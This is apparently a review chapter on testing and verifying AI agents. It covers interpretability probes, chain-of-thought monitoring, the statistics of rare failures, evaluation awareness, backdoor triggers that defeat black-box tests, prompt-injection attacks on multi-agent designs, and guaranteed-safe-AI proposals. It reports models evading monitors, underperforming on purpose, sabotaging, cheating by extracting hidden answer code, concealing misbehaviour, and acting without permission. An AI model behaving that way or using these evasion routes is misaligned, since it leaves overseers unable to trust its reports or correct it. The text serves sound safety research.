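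Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for beliefs in six open language models. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 sources it had not been trained on and decoded the beliefs from its activations. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance. Inserting a different belief over the last ten symbols moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. This worked best in the last third of the layers, where the edited models sometimes predicted as accurately as unedited ones. After edits to earlier layers, later layers often restored the original information, so the lack of an effect from an early edit doesn't show that the belief is unimportant.

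The edits don't fully isolate the belief, because changing the belief also changes the next-symbol prediction it contains. Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. These networks predict symbols rather than choose actions, so the results also provide little evidence about whether an agent would act on a decoded warning.

### Finding a plan in a network that plays Sokoban

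Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game from rewards alone. The paper says that a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the network's future actions from its current memory, and editing that memory changes the actions to match the new reading.

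One probe predicted which way a box would leave each square, up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Another predicted the agent's own direction. Both performed fairly well, scoring 86 and 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false detections. When the researchers edited the memory to change the box reading, the agent acted accordingly in 49.3% of cases, compared with only 7.1% for edits to the agent's direction. Some failures occurred because the requested push would have trapped a box. Counting any of the three alternative directions as a success raised the rates to 82.5% and 20.7%.

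The probes also helped to explain why the network sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the network uses them to improve its plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. The researchers edited these channels and counted an edit as successful if the agent took any of the alternative actions.

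| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent's direction, through the earlier probe | 20.7% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, through the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Channels that hold the next action | 98.9–99.7% |

The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The earlier probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In another test, the researchers erased what 59 plan-related channels had carried over from the previous step, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, so the plan-related channels held most, but not all, of the long-term information.

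The 2024 study found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or had a way to choose between them, but reported low confidence in this negative result. The 2025 study found both. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and competing directions suppress one another until the strongest dominates. A negative result from a probe is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is absent.

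The later study also found a difference between the network's internal criterion and its training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the channels don't represent the length of a plan. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in ordinary play, and testing the agent's score would be unlikely to reveal it.

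### A memory that never stores the alarm

Suppose training has set w to 0, so the alarm agent never stores an alarm. With c = 20, its best policy is to stop at every junction, so it passes every test for hazard entries. Its transition table still shows the fault, because an alarm leaves it calm with probability 1. If the designer later lowers c to 5 and re-optimises the policy, going scores 0.4 on average and stopping scores 0. The agent then goes at every junction and enters a hazard in 10% of runs. With perfect memory, it would stop for every alarm at c = 5.

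To check whether a network fails to store an alarm, the inspector starts two copies with identical memories, gives one an alarm and the other a blank, and then compares their memories. If the memories still match exactly, nothing the agent does later can depend on the alarm unless the environment provides another sign of it. A behavioural test could also show that the alarm has no effect at the junction, but not whether the agent failed to store it, forgot it on the way or ignored it on arrival. This matters because each fault needs a different repair.

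If the two memories differ, the inspector still has to find out whether the difference lasts and whether the policy uses it. Suppose a network stores the alarm in two numbers, each 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and stops the vehicle if their sum is at least 0.5. After an alarm, setting either number to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so the vehicle still stops. An inspector who edits one number at a time would wrongly conclude that the policy uses neither.

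Emneby and colleagues guarded against this error by searching for effective combinations of directions. In Llama-2-7B, they found none among the 100 directions with the most weight in the plain probe. But those directions held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, and an inspector can't try every combination in a large network.

The agent can also store information in the world, such as in the vehicle's position. Suppose it steers to the left side of the corridor after an alarm, then forgets the alarm, and stops at the junction if it sees the left wall close by. Halfway along the corridor, its memory contains no trace of the alarm, so an inspector who looks there would wrongly predict that it will enter the hazard instead of stopping. Moving the vehicle back to the centre would erase the warning without directly changing the agent's memory. To find this dependence, the inspector has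 to intervene on the vehicle's position as well as on the agent's activations.

### Should training use the inspection?

A designer can inspect an agent after training to decide whether to accept it, or inspect it during training to influence how it turns out. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued for inspection during training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. Its alternative, "intentional design", splits each gradient update into parts that people can label and lets the developer choose which ones the model learns.

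In the essay's example, a model trained on arithmetic problems solved in pirate language gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. The developer wants to keep only the part of the update that improves arithmetic. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns to express the same style another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviour.

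Critics object that optimising against a check makes the check less informative. The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose the network stores its memory of the alarm in two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and multiplies each by 0.95 at every blank step. The policy stops if h₁ is at least 0.5, and a probe reports "alarm remembered" if h₂ is at least 0.5. Both numbers fall below 0.5 after 14 blank steps, so the probe correctly indicates that the agent has forgotten the alarm.

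Now the designer adds a reward that rises with h₂. Gradient ascent raises the multiplier for h₂, say to 0.99, but this reward does not affect the multiplier for h₁. The probe then indicates a remembered alarm in corridors of up to 68 blank steps, while the vehicle still enters hazards in every corridor of 14 or more. If the reward had depended on h₁ instead, the same training would have improved the agent. Whether training with a probe helps depends on how strongly the probe's output depends on what drives the behaviour.

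Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe fails in this way, but reports a version that did not. Its researchers used a probe to detect hallucinations (false statements a language model presents as fact) and rewarded the model for avoiding them. They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained had to change what it wrote. A designer can similarly score the alarm agent on a frozen transition rule. Goodfire says that the training reduced hallucinations and that the probe still detected them in the trained model, even after training on up to billions of tokens. These are the company's own results, and a probe that still works after this training may fail under stronger training pressure or for another behaviour.

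Another objection is that developers need interpretability as an independent test of the finished model, and may lose that test if they also train with it. Goodfire calls this "a real tension" and suggests using lightweight tools during training and reserving different, more thorough ones for the final check. In the corridor example, an inspector who edits h₂ after training would find that the vehicle doesn't respond, which would show that the probe is misleading. But Goodfire concedes that such solutions are hypothetical so far, and that tools with shared assumptions may share blind spots. The most successful tools to date share an assumption about how networks represent information.

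### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It is easier to read than activations, but it may leave out what determines the action. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of *monitorability* as the extent to which the text contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

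According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has also said that the monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, which supports using inspection results to guide revisions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

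The overview also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks. A monitor that relies partly on written reasoning could raise fewer flags because the model behaves better, because its reasoning reveals less, or both. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

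The Astra results show that a check can become less informative from one model to the next, but they don't settle the dispute over training, because the overview doesn't attribute the decline to optimisation against the monitors. A separate concern is that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in ways nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

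OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The Sokoban network shows that such auditing is possible on a small scale. It also runs its layers repeatedly before each move and produces no text, yet researchers could find its plan and edit it. They could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels, even though it plays only one game.

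## How much can testing establish?

A designer who can neither verify an agent nor read its internal states can still run it many times and count the violations. If the runs are independent and each breaks the requirement with probability r, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − r)^n. To show with 95% confidence that r is at most 0.001, n must be large enough that an agent exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

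0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The designer therefore needs 2,995 clean runs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure for software that reads financial documents, but only as an illustration, not a recommended sample size. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

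The test often rejects agents that meet the requirement. A model checker can prove from the alarm agent's tables that, with w = 1, p = 0.001 and T = 10, its true violation rate is 0.000996, but this agent passes the test only about 5% of the time. The designer would need about 130 million runs to have a 50% chance of showing by ordinary testing that its rate is below the limit. An agent that passes the 2,995-run test 90% of the time has a true rate of about 0.000035, which is 1/28 of the limit.

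The designer can allow a few violations in exchange for more runs, as long as the number allowed is fixed before the test starts. This helps an agent that is comfortably below the limit:

| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.0003 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 41% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 58% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 71% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot under a looser requirement. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

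A designer who restarts the count after every violation loses the guarantee, because an agent at the limit of 0.001 will always pass eventually. It takes about 19,000 runs on average to produce 2,995 clean runs in a row. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for designers who want to check results as they arrive. The rule uses an upper bound on the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure. With high probability the bound holds throughout the test, so the designer can stop as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold.

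A clean result is also weak evidence about rates much lower than 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence by how far a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, shifts the odds between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5% by a factor of about 14. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million.

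Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, argues that improving attacks is a more efficient way to get evidence than running more prompts. If a procedure produces harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the procedure succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attempt provides no evidence. Testers therefore also need to know how often the procedure succeeds against safe models, which published attack success rates don't show.

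### Testing many candidates

A design loop tests one agent after another, which gives unsafe agents many chances to pass. If it produces 100 candidates that each sit at the limit of 0.001, about five of them will pass the 2,995-run test by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5%, the designer can allow each candidate a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly. Each candidate then needs about 7,600 clean runs on fresh cases, or 760,000 for all 100. The number of runs per candidate grows slowly as candidates are added (10,000 candidates would need about 12,200 each), so the total grows faster than the number of candidates. The error budget for updates applies the same idea when the number of versions isn't known in advance.

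Choosing the candidate with the highest score adds an upward bias, because it favours candidates that were lucky in the test as well as good ones. Consider 100 identical copies of the alarm agent with w = 0.99, p = 0.01, T = 10 and c = 20, whose true expected reward is 0.53. If the designer runs each copy 100 times, about 35 copies will enter no hazard, and the best of those will typically show an average reward of about 0.84. That is higher than the 0.72 an agent with perfect memory earns on average. Retesting the winner on new runs removes the bias and gives 0.53 on average.

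When failures are rare, ordinary tests may not distinguish between candidate agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues compared 50 versions of an agent that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. After 500,000 random test runs, more than the agent's training had used, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

### Reusing one test set

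Fresh runs take a lot of resources, so designers often test every revision on the same fixed set of cases. The calculation for 100 candidates then no longer applies, because it assumes that the designer chose each candidate without any knowledge of the test cases. An agent revised in response to its failures on a test set may have learned to handle only those cases. In the extreme case, an agent with a table of the right action for each of the 2,995 cases passes every test, whatever it does elsewhere.

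Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a test set can easily inflate a classifier's score, even when nobody intends to cheat. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used the test set to check which attributes' correlations with the label held up, then built a classifier from the 500 of those that correlated best in training. The classifier scored over 63% on the same test set, but about 50% on new data.

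Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the designer and the test set. The designer submits a quantity to measure, such as a candidate's accuracy. If its averages on the training and test data are close, the algorithm returns only the training average, so the designer learns almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test average with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering questions altogether. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment, Thresholdout reported the classifier's accuracy to within its tolerance of 0.04.

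Thresholdout is poorly suited to rare violations because the number of test cases it needs grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. For 100 questions and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives 7.6 million cases, not counting a constant that raises the number further.

Another of their methods returns only pass or fail, and works better for a strict limit. They prove that reuse multiplies the chance of a wrong pass by at most the number of different sequences of answers the designer could have received. In a loop that stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail", so there is only one possible sequence. One secret set of about 7,600 corridor cases can then serve all 100 candidates, instead of 760,000 fresh ones. Letting the designer continue after up to two passes requires a set of about 16,100.

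This saving depends on telling the designer nothing else. The loops that join verification to training work because they return counterexamples, but returning counterexamples from a test set quickly reveals its contents. If each failed test shows the designer one case the candidate got wrong, the same bound requires about 1.4 million cases, nearly twice as many as fresh tests would need. The designer is better off splitting the cases, as Seldonian algorithms do, into one set for finding failures and another reserved for the verdict.

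### Looking for rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test, then corrects for this with the same kind of weights that high-confidence policy improvement uses. Here a run's weight is its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is correct on average if the test can produce every failure that can occur in use.

The alarm agent with w = 1, p = 0.001 and T = 10 shows how much simulation this can save. Only runs with a hazard can violate the requirement, so the designer can simulate those alone and multiply the resulting violation rate by 0.1, the probability of a hazard. The designer can also raise the chance of forgetting at each blank step from 0.1% to 10%. If the agent forgets at the first blank step, the run then counts as 0.001 of a violation, because hazards are ten times as common as usual and forgetting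 at that step is a hundred times as common.

| What the designer simulates | Runs needed for a standard error of 10% of the true rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | about 100,000 |
| Runs with a hazard | about 9,900 |
| Runs with a hazard and frequent forgetting | about 70 |

The designer must know which events lead to a violation and be able to change their probabilities. Uesato and colleagues replaced this knowledge with a neural network that predicts failures. The final humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely for a network to learn from, so they trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. They then tested the final agent mostly from starting positions that the predictor rated as risky, and weighted the results to correct for this. Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took 15,000 runs, compared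 with 510,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, the numbers were 750 and 11,000.

The method assumes that the earlier agents fail in similar ways to the final one. If the last part of training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the starting positions that lead to it as safe. The estimate is still correct on average, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples it will often be too low. They suggest running random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

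Two papers adapt rare-event sampling to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws outputs from a second model and weights them to match the model under test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample directly from the model under test, so they don't need to train a second one. They periodically shift effort towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the failure being tested for.

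Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A search algorithm controls the random events in a simulator and receives a reward for reaching a failure, with a larger reward for a more probable sequence of events. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of collisions. They searched for events that bring two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and found them in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three.

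These percentages are not failure rates, because the search steers the simulation towards failures. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. The search is useful for finding specific failures, such as encounters in which the system told all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they came closer together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness in coordinating aircraft in pairs. Lee and colleagues note that when a search finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may have missed them.

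A third approach extrapolates from test results to failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A language model may answer a harmful request safely in nearly every sample but still have a small chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance, p, for each of several hundred requests and looked at how the largest value grows with the number of requests. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extended the line to rarer scores.

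For example, suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. On this line, every tenfold increase in requests divides −log p by 1.5, so the forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000 is about 1.7%, even though a test with one sample per request would probably have shown nothing.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from only 900. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. The method depends heavily on ten data points and assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests. It also needs test data that show some sign of the risk. The one-number network never loses an alarm within 13 blank steps, so measurements from shorter corridors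 put the chance of failure at exactly zero and provide no trend to extrapolate.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

More runs reduce the uncertainty about the conditions tested, but can't show what happens under conditions that never occur in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. He turns this into a theorem about two agents that behave identically except in some trigger condition, such as snow. The trigger occurs in a fraction ε of the tests and a fraction δ of real use, and L is the extra harm the unsafe agent does when it occurs. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the harm in use from m random tests, the average error for at least one of the two agents is no less than

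(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The one-number network and an agent with perfect memory behave identically in corridors of up to 13 blank steps, but in longer ones the network enters a hazard in 10% of runs, so L = 0.1. If only one test corridor in 10,000 is long but every corridor in real use is long, the bound on the error after 2,995 tests is still about 1.9 percentage points, more than 18 times the limit of 0.001. A larger test would eventually include enough long corridors, but if the test can never include one, ε is zero and the bound never falls. The best remedy is to find out which conditions occur in real use and test the agent under those conditions.

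The theorem covers testers who draw cases at random. For testers who choose each case based on earlier results, Srivastava proves a weaker bound, about εL/4 when the number of tests is small compared with 1/ε. The proof relies on a trigger scattered so evenly over the possible inputs that no strategy finds it faster than guessing. This also makes the trigger as rare in use as in testing, on average, so the hidden risk is small too.

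A third theorem concerns an agent with a trigger that is absent from the tests but present in every case during deployment. The trigger depends on a cryptographic function that the tester can't compute, and someone in the deployment environment holds the secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can tell this unsafe agent from a safe one by its behaviour, so no black-box test can work for every possible agent. The theorem doesn't establish that gradient training tends to produce agents with such triggers, and its conclusion no longer holds if the tester can compute the function.

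Srivastava also claims that a probe of the agent's internals overcomes the barrier, and gives the number of samples required. That part of the proof seems to contain an error, because the correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't account for how often each reading occurs. With a 90% accurate probe and a trigger in 10% of cases, the estimate of the harm under the trigger would be a weighted average of that harm (56%) and the harm in ordinary cases (44%).

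Making a run longer also changes the conditions. If a designer knows that the alarm agent forgets with the same probability at every blank step, a forgetting rate of at most 0.0001 over 10 steps guarantees a rate of at most 0.001 over 100. Showing the lower rate takes about 30,000 runs without forgetting in the 10-step corridor, whereas testing the 0.001 limit directly takes 2,995 such runs in the 100-step corridor. The designer can't assume a similar rule for a recurrent network unless somebody proves one.

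### When the agent responds to the test

A test measures an agent's behaviour only as well as the scoring captures it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

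| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. Each confidence interval covers the uncertainty under only one scoring rule, so the intervals don't resolve the disagreement. Repeating the same tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule is right.

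An agent may also behave differently because it detects the test, even if it has no intention to deceive. Suppose every training corridor has a lamp at the entrance, and gradient ascent finds a transition rule that stores the alarm only when the lamp is lit. The vehicle then stops for every alarm on the test track, where the lamp is always on, but drives into every hazard on a road with no lamp. Even a million clean runs on the track would not reveal the fault unless testers switched off the lamp. With a language model, testers would find it much harder to list all the cues that might distinguish a test from real use.

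*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of six models. In every model, the probe at the best layer could tell test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance. Being able to decode this difference doesn't establish that the models act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect on behaviour is often small. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found only a limited effect on behaviour when models say they are being tested.

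Even a small average effect can violate a strict requirement, since a change in one run in a hundred is ten times the corridor's limit. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, further tests mostly show that strategy again, so their results aren't independent evidence.

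METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such open misconduct, because it suggests OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. A later model that misbehaved much less in tests could therefore worry METR more if training had taught the model to avoid detection. METR writes that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

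## Do these guarantees extend to language-model agents?

A language-model agent consists of a trained model and the software around it, called a harness. The harness sends text to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, and adds the results to the text for the next call. Gradient training sets the model's weights, which usually stay fixed while the agent is in use. The agent state, which changes from step to step, consists of the contents of the context window (the text the model can read in one call) and any notes or files the agent has saved.

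If s is the agent state, a the tool call and o the tool's output, the transition rule is

s′ = H(s, a, o; θ),

where H is the harness and θ stands for the model's weights. The weights appear in the formula because many harnesses ask the model to summarise old text when the context window fills up. The rest of H is ordinary code that decides what to add, cut or save, and no gradient has touched it.

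Suppose a user starts a long task with the instruction never to delete files outside the working directory. If the harness keeps the most recent 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and each step adds 2,000, the instruction drops out after 50 steps. Further training helps only if the model learns to copy the instruction into its notes before then. If the harness instead has the model write summaries, and each summary keeps the instruction with probability 99%, the instruction is still there after ten summaries with probability 0.90 and after fifty with probability 0.61. This is the same kind of forgetting as the alarm agent's. An engineer can fix it by making the harness repeat the instruction at the start of every call. A short proof about the code then shows that the model always receives the instruction, but it doesn't show that the model obeys it.

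### Loops that redesign the software

A line of code has no gradient, so designers who want to improve a harness automatically have to search. They propose a change, run the new version and keep it if it scores well.

*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that does not change the model's weights. It starts from an agent that makes a single model call, and runs for ten rounds. In each round, a language model reads the records of 15 training episodes and updates a running list of recurring failures. The optimiser, also a language model, picks a few failures to work on, chooses an earlier version to start from, and rewrites up to three components of the harness, which may include its memory. The version with the best validation score is then tested on new tasks. In a crafting game, for example, agents kept failing because they wrote "get quartz" where the game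 expected "get 1 quartz". ADIAS found and fixed the faulty command, while a variant without the running list never found the error.

The resulting agents averaged 78.4 out of 100 across five benchmarks, compared with 62.6 for the best rival method and 52.2 for a handwritten agent. Some of the individual gains are small. On the customer-service benchmark, the resulting agent scored 81.3 and the handwritten agent scored 75.0. Every score on that benchmark is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test had 32 episodes, so the difference may come from two episodes.

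The scores measure task success, not safety. ADIAS labels a failure "confirmed fixed" once it stays absent for two evaluations in a row, but this is weak evidence that a rare failure has been fixed. A failure that occurs in 1% of episodes would be absent from two sets of 15 episodes about 74% of the time, even if it had not been fixed.

Jiang and colleagues keep the tasks, the evaluator and the model outside the workspace where the loop edits code, so an edit can't change the score directly. DGM-Hyperagents, one of the systems they compare with, also lets the agent rewrite the mechanism that generates later improvements. This kind of freedom concerns Wang and colleagues, who argue that current safety work concentrates on an agent's memory and reward rather than on how it learns or which changes it accepts.

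Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, include safety in the search itself. They design systems of several language-model agents that exchange messages and use tools, and they assume that an attacker can replace the instructions of one agent with malicious ones. The designer looks for the system that maximises the average of

q(normal run) + η · s(run under attack),

where q measures quality, s measures safety and η, the weight on safety, is 1 in the experiments. One language model proposes a design. Another tries 25 attacks on it and reports the five strongest, which the first model uses to propose a better design. Judge models rate quality and safety from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 episodes, the safety judge agreed closely with human ratings.

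The starting designs already had two common restrictions on the agents' tools. The next table gives their safety ratings. Each rating under attack is the average over the five strongest attacks.

| Task | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | MaMa design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
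| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The improved designs often require one agent to request an action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. In a separate test, the attacker had to make a particular agent carry out a particular harmful action, and a fixed rule decided whether the attack had succeeded. Compared with the two tool restrictions, MaMa reduced the success rate from 56% to 17% in travel planning and from 47% to 25% in code generation. The defences also worked against some attacks that the search had not used. When attackers hid instructions in tool outputs, their success rate fell from 21% to under 1% in travel planning but stayed at about 10% in code generation, where a simpler defence did slightly better.

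MaMa's mathematical problem is defined in terms of the most damaging attack possible, but its algorithm uses the worst of 25 attempts. In the robust design loop of Galesloot and colleagues, a verifier finds the worst world in the family with certainty. A high safety rating in MaMa may mean only that the attacker missed something, although a low rating does show that the design is vulnerable. Averaging can also hide a serious failure, because four attacks rated 5 and one rated 1 average 4.2. The objective also adds quality to safety, so a one-point gain in quality offsets a one-point loss in safety.

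Neither loop computes a gradient, so the convergence theorems for gradient ascent don't apply to either. Nöther and colleagues mention related work that trains the proposing model by reinforcement learning. Gradients shape the proposals in that work, but the system still has to run the resulting code to test it.

### Where the assumptions of the proofs fail

The agents in MaMa's main experiments run on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. That is about 500 times as many as the largest classifier in the 2026 verification competition, and over 900,000 times as many as the competition's small vision transformers, which the leading tool already could not handle in many cases. A typical competition problem also concerns small changes to one image, while an agent's safety requirement should hold for any text that its tools might return.

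An agent with limited storage has finitely many states, so in principle it is a finite-state controller and a solver could compute its exact risk. In practice there are too many states for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible contents, compared with about 10^10 states in the Bluetooth analysis. An agent that can write files or post on websites can also store information outside its context, with no clear upper limit.

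The calculation would also need the probability of every tool output given everything the agent has done. Nobody has these probabilities for an agent that browses the web or writes to people.

The third assumption is a written requirement that a verifier can evaluate on every run. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. "Stay within the authorised scope" is a sensible requirement, but it is hard to verify because whether an action meets it depends on what the user meant.

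Developers also discover some requirements only when an agent breaks them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. In this design loop, failures noticed during use take the place of a verifier's counterexamples. The loop can correct those failures, but it gives no bound on unnoticed ones.

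### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers build the missing pieces that a proof needs instead of giving up on proof. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof about the alarm agent is a small example. Its world model is the corridor with its probabilities, its specification is the 0.001 limit on hazard entries, and its verifier is the solver.

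For larger problems, AI systems could help experts write the world model and could search for the proofs. People would still have to examine the model and the specification. They would not need to trust the AI that found a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check it, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. If a network with billions of parameters produces something smaller, such as a plan or a controller, the verifier can analyse that instead. Carr and colleagues similarly verified a finite-state controller instead of the recurrent network it came from.

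The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach, with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as programme director. The original plan included trials in applications such as energy networks, where engineers already have mathematical models of the equipment.

Critics object that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough for such proofs to cover the risks that matter most. For example, an agent that emails a company's employees causes harm if an employee acts on a mistaken message. Without data on how employees respond, the probability that one acts on a mistake could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. There is also no proven limit on how often the language model makes mistakes, so the worst-case bound on the probability of harm is 100%. The only agent that passes is one that sends no email, like the vehicle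 that stops at every junction. The user could use past data to narrow the range for employees' responses, perhaps to between 0 and 1%. But employees who have received a hundred correct messages may stop checking them, and the true probability would then rise above 1%.

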